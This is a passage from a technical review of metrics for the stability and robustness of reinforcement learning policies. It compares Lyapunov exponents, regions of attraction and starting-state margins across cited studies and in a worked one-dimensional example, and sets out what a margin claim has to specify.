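| Gain, phase and delay margins | Feedback loop | Any loop error, near the goal | Worst case | No, unless estimated from runs | Only for delay | Exact for a linear model, otherwise an estimate | Very low with a model, repeated runs without one |

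No metric in the table combines a proof with coverage of large changes to the starting state and a computation that stays manageable as the number of state components grows. Nasir and Zenati give the computation needed for their finite-time map as the number of grid states times the horizon. With 100 values per component and a horizon of 20 steps, two components take 200,000 simulated steps, and all eight components of their lunar lander would take 2 × 10¹⁷.

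### How surveys sort the metrics

Pullum (2022), in *Review of Metrics to Measure the Stability, Robustness and Resilience*, sorted 248 papers from 2002 to 2020 into 76 on stability, 169 on robustness and 3 on resilience. Pullum found little agreement on what these words mean, and 104 of the robustness papers also mention stability. Pullum defines stability as a property of the learning algorithm, meaning that a small change in the training data should produce a similar model. A Lyapunov exponent doesn't fit this definition because it describes the behaviour of a single trained policy.

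The review also groups papers by what their policies were meant to withstand. Among the papers with quantitative metrics, the largest groups are changes in the environment (41 papers), disturbances and uncertainty (35) and no stated aim (35). There is no group for a changed starting state, so evidence about it is scattered. The walker study by Talele and Byl appears twice, once as a stability paper about perturbed inputs and once as a robustness paper about changing environments. The gain and delay margins of Turchetta and colleagues are in the same category as tracking errors. Only two papers are in the category for the size of the stability region.

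Pullum also built a decision tree for choosing a metric. In one example, a control system that has to cope with a changing environment, Pullum (2023), in the published version of the review, recommends the size of the stability region, error bounds, value-based guarantees and Lyapunov theory, alone or together. This advice is too loose, because a region of attraction describes one closed loop and a changed environment creates a different one. In the running example, tuning the gain for the widest region leaves almost no tolerance for a stronger actuator.

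*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes robustness from resilience more clearly, for agents that relieve congestion on a power grid. Its resilience metrics measure how far performance falls after a perturbation and how quickly it recovers. The main one is the area between the reward curves of the perturbed and unperturbed systems. Others count the episodes until the reward reaches its lowest point and until it recovers.

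The framework perturbs the agent's inputs, not the state of the grid, but the area also works for a changed start. Suppose the running example receives a reward of −|s| at each step and begins at the goal. It recovers from pushes to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, with areas of 1.2, 3.5 and 6.9. After a push to exactly 1, the area grows without limit. The area therefore gives some warning of the edge, whereas the exponent is the same for all three recoveries. The area isn't a margin, though, because a slow but safe recovery can also make it large.

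*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) also treats resilience as separate from success and safety. Its "stability" score measures how much an agent's behaviour changes when someone rewords an instruction without changing its meaning. This score is unrelated to a Lyapunov exponent, although both are called measures of stability.

### Comparisons on the same policies

No published study appears to have ranked the same reinforcement learning policies by all three of exponent, region of attraction and starting-state margin. The closest comparisons use other metrics. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced several reliability measures and showed that they reveal strengths and weaknesses that average performance hides. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined four of those measures with others specific to epidemic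 control, and concluded that a ranking by mean reward was not robust to the choice of metrics.

*RoboEval* (2025) compared policies on eight robot-manipulation tasks. The policy with the highest success rate was best on only 33 percent of the other metrics. In a box-packing task, π₀.₅ succeeded in 54 percent of trials and another policy, ACT, in 48 percent, a difference well within the reported error. But ACT moved more smoothly, with a quarter of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). These metrics measure ordinary performance, not sensitivity to the starting state. But since even they disagree this often, the more varied metrics in the table above probably don't all favour the same policy.

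### Reversed rankings

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault report both an exponent and a return for the original policies, before any retraining, which allows a partial test of whether the two metrics agree. On the humanoid's walking task, PPO's exponent is 0.012 and SAC's is 0.192, so PPO is 16 times less sensitive, but its return is 28 compared with SAC's 920. The metrics favour different algorithms on four of the five tasks with complete figures, although the exponents on one of the four, the walker's walking task, are too uncertain to separate the algorithms. On the fifth, the walker's running task, SAC does better on both metrics.

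A policy with a low exponent doesn't always fail, either. PPO's exponent on the walker's standing task is 0.008, close to its value on the humanoid's walking task, but its return on the standing task is 959. The exponent alone can't distinguish a policy that does its task almost perfectly from one that hardly does it. Ranking by exponent alone would even put the no-action controller in Young and Pugeault's 2024 study ahead of every trained policy on the walker and cheetah tasks.

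*Active Predicting Coding* (2022) warns of the same problem with its own stability metric, which measures how steady an agent's rewards are late in training. An agent stuck with a poor policy can also score well, so the paper recommends reporting the average return alongside the metric, which is good advice for exponents too.

Metrics can also disagree when every policy works. Multiplying the action in the running example by a gain g gives policies that all converge from starts near the goal. In the table below, the tolerated gain error is the largest factor by which the gain can be either multiplied or divided with the policy still converging. The cost is the undiscounted sum of s² + u² from a start near the goal, divided by the square of the starting distance.

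| Gain g | Exponent at the goal | Tolerated gain error | Edge of the region | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | −0.97 | 1.62 | 1.07 | 4.24 |
| 1.15 | −1.29 | 1.72 | 1.12 | 4.30 |
| 4/3 | −∞ | 1.50 | 1.22 | 5.00 |
| 1.9 | −0.16 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 32.9 |

Each metric has a different best gain. The cost is lowest near 1.08, and the gain margin is most balanced near 1.15. Local convergence is fastest at 4/3, where the closed loop has zero slope at the goal and small deviations shrink faster than any exponential. The set of converging starts is largest near 2. The disagreement matters less at moderate gains. At 1.2, the cost is only 4 percent above its minimum and the tolerated gain error is 1.67, but the set of converging starts is 18 percent narrower than its maximum.

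Even scores from the same paper can conflict. In Nasir and Zenati's Scattered Blocks world, MBR rose from 0.090 to 0.110 between training episodes 150 and 750, and ASAS fell from 0.82 to 0.77. They interpret both changes as improvements. Over the same period, TASAS rose from 0.050 to 0.224, meaning the traps became more than four times as strong. Someone deciding which version of the policy to keep would have to choose which score to rely on. TASAS is probably the best guide of the three, because it checks whether runs escape.

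### Exponents from different papers

On the walker's walking task, Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.161 in the 2024 study and SAC had 0.066 in *GIFT*. The two studies used different simulators, estimators and numbers of starts, so the lower exponent may not mean that SAC is less sensitive.

The 2026 tasks come from *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), which modified some of the original models to make them run faster. Its walker has a physics step of 0.005 seconds, at most four contact points and two solver iterations (passes to compute the contact forces). *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) shows how much such settings vary for a single robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid. One toolkit models it with 34 collision shapes and ten solver iterations, while MuJoCo Playground uses five contact pairs and three iterations. These settings could change an exponent, since small gaps between trajectories can grow abruptly when a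 foot lands, but no one seems to have measured by how much.

Individual runs would still differ if the settings matched, because a rounding difference of 10⁻⁷ that grows exponentially at 0.161 per step reaches a size of 1 after about 100 steps. Two equally accurate simulators can therefore produce quite different runs but the same exponent.

The time step also matters, because these exponents are rates per step. If a gap grows at a rate of 5 per second, the exponent is 0.1 for a policy that acts every 0.02 seconds and 0.05 for one that acts every 0.01 seconds. Dividing the exponent by the step length removes this difference, as does expressing the Lyapunov time, the measure Rudd-Jones and colleagues use, in seconds. But a policy that acts twice as often is a different controller, so its growth rate per second may also differ.

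The two studies also estimated growth differently, the first with displaced copies and the second with Jacobians. With displaced copies, the estimate depends on the size of the displacement and the time between resets, which the user must choose in the method Dubeibe describes in *Optimal conditions for the numerical calculation of the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2013). At s = 1 in the running example, the true exponent is 0.693, which the Jacobian gives exactly. With a displacement of 0.001 and a reset every ten steps, the estimate is 0.79 if the copy starts on the outside and 0.63 if it starts on the inside. Reducing the displacement to 0.0001 changes these estimates to 0.70 and 0.69.

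*Numerical integration of variational equations* (2010) also favors derivatives. *Numerical analysis of Lyapunov Times for Trans-Neptunian Objects and Main-Belt Asteroids* (2026) adds that displaced copies tend to overestimate the exponent, and advises against using them when motion is regular or nearly so. Orbits have almost no friction, so this warning may not fully apply to robots. Still, the small positive exponents of Dreamer V3 on the cart-pole tasks should be rechecked, because the motion there may be close to regular. The much larger exponents on the walker tasks are less doubtful.

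State scaling matters most when an exponent is close to zero. Let L be the matrix that converts the state to new units, and let e₀ and e_T be the directions of a small gap at the start and after T steps, as vectors of length 1. According to *Comparison of covariant and orthogonal Lyapunov vectors* (2010), the conversion changes the finite-time exponent by

(1/T) · ln(‖Le_T‖ / ‖Le₀‖)

This term disappears as T grows. Over 1,000 steps, switching angles from radians to degrees changes the exponent by at most 0.004, which is negligible next to the SAC humanoid's original exponent of 0.192. After GIFT, however, SAC's exponents on the three humanoid tasks are between 0.0034 and 0.0057, so the choice of units could account for much of their size. Skokos noted in 2008 that no one had systematically studied how the choice of norm affects the qualitative behaviour of finite-time indicators of chaos.

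Comparing relative changes within each study is safer, because most of these differences affect the figures both before and after training. On the walker's walking task, GIFT produced a 93 percent reduction and the 2024 penalty a 13 percent reduction. GIFT's larger effect is therefore probably real, although the two methods started from different policies.

### What a margin claim must state

"A stability margin of 0.1" could mean many things, even for a system with one state component. A usable claim must specify the success condition, the reference start, the norm, the horizon, the set of perturbations and the kind of assurance. The first row below describes the running example starting at 0.9, with convergence to 0 as the success condition. Every other row changes one of these six choices, but limiting the horizon also requires a success condition that a short run can meet.

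| Item | Choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None changed | Any single change to the start, no time limit | 0.1 |
| Success condition | The run must also avoid an obstacle from 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 |
| Reference start | 0 instead of 0.9 | 1 |
| Norm | Multiples of a typical disturbance of 0.05 | 2 |
| Horizon | The state only has to stay below 1.5 for three steps | 0.148 |
| Perturbation set | Changes towards 0 only | 1.9 |
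| Perturbation set | The same outward push twice, at the start and after the first step | 0.066 |
| Assurance | A search has found a failing start at 1.01 | At most 0.11 |
| Assurance | A certificate covers starts from −0.95 to 0.95 | At least 0.05 |

The pendulum certificate of Nasir and Zenati specifies a region, a horizon and a tolerance, but its success condition is met whenever two runs end close together, even if the pendulum does not end upright. Its norm also gives one radian of angle the same weight as one radian per second of angular velocity, with no reason given.

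A complete claim for the running example is that the state still converges to 0, with no time limit, if its starting value of 0.9 is changed once by less than 0.1 in either direction. The proof uses the Lyapunov function V = s² and applies to the exact model.
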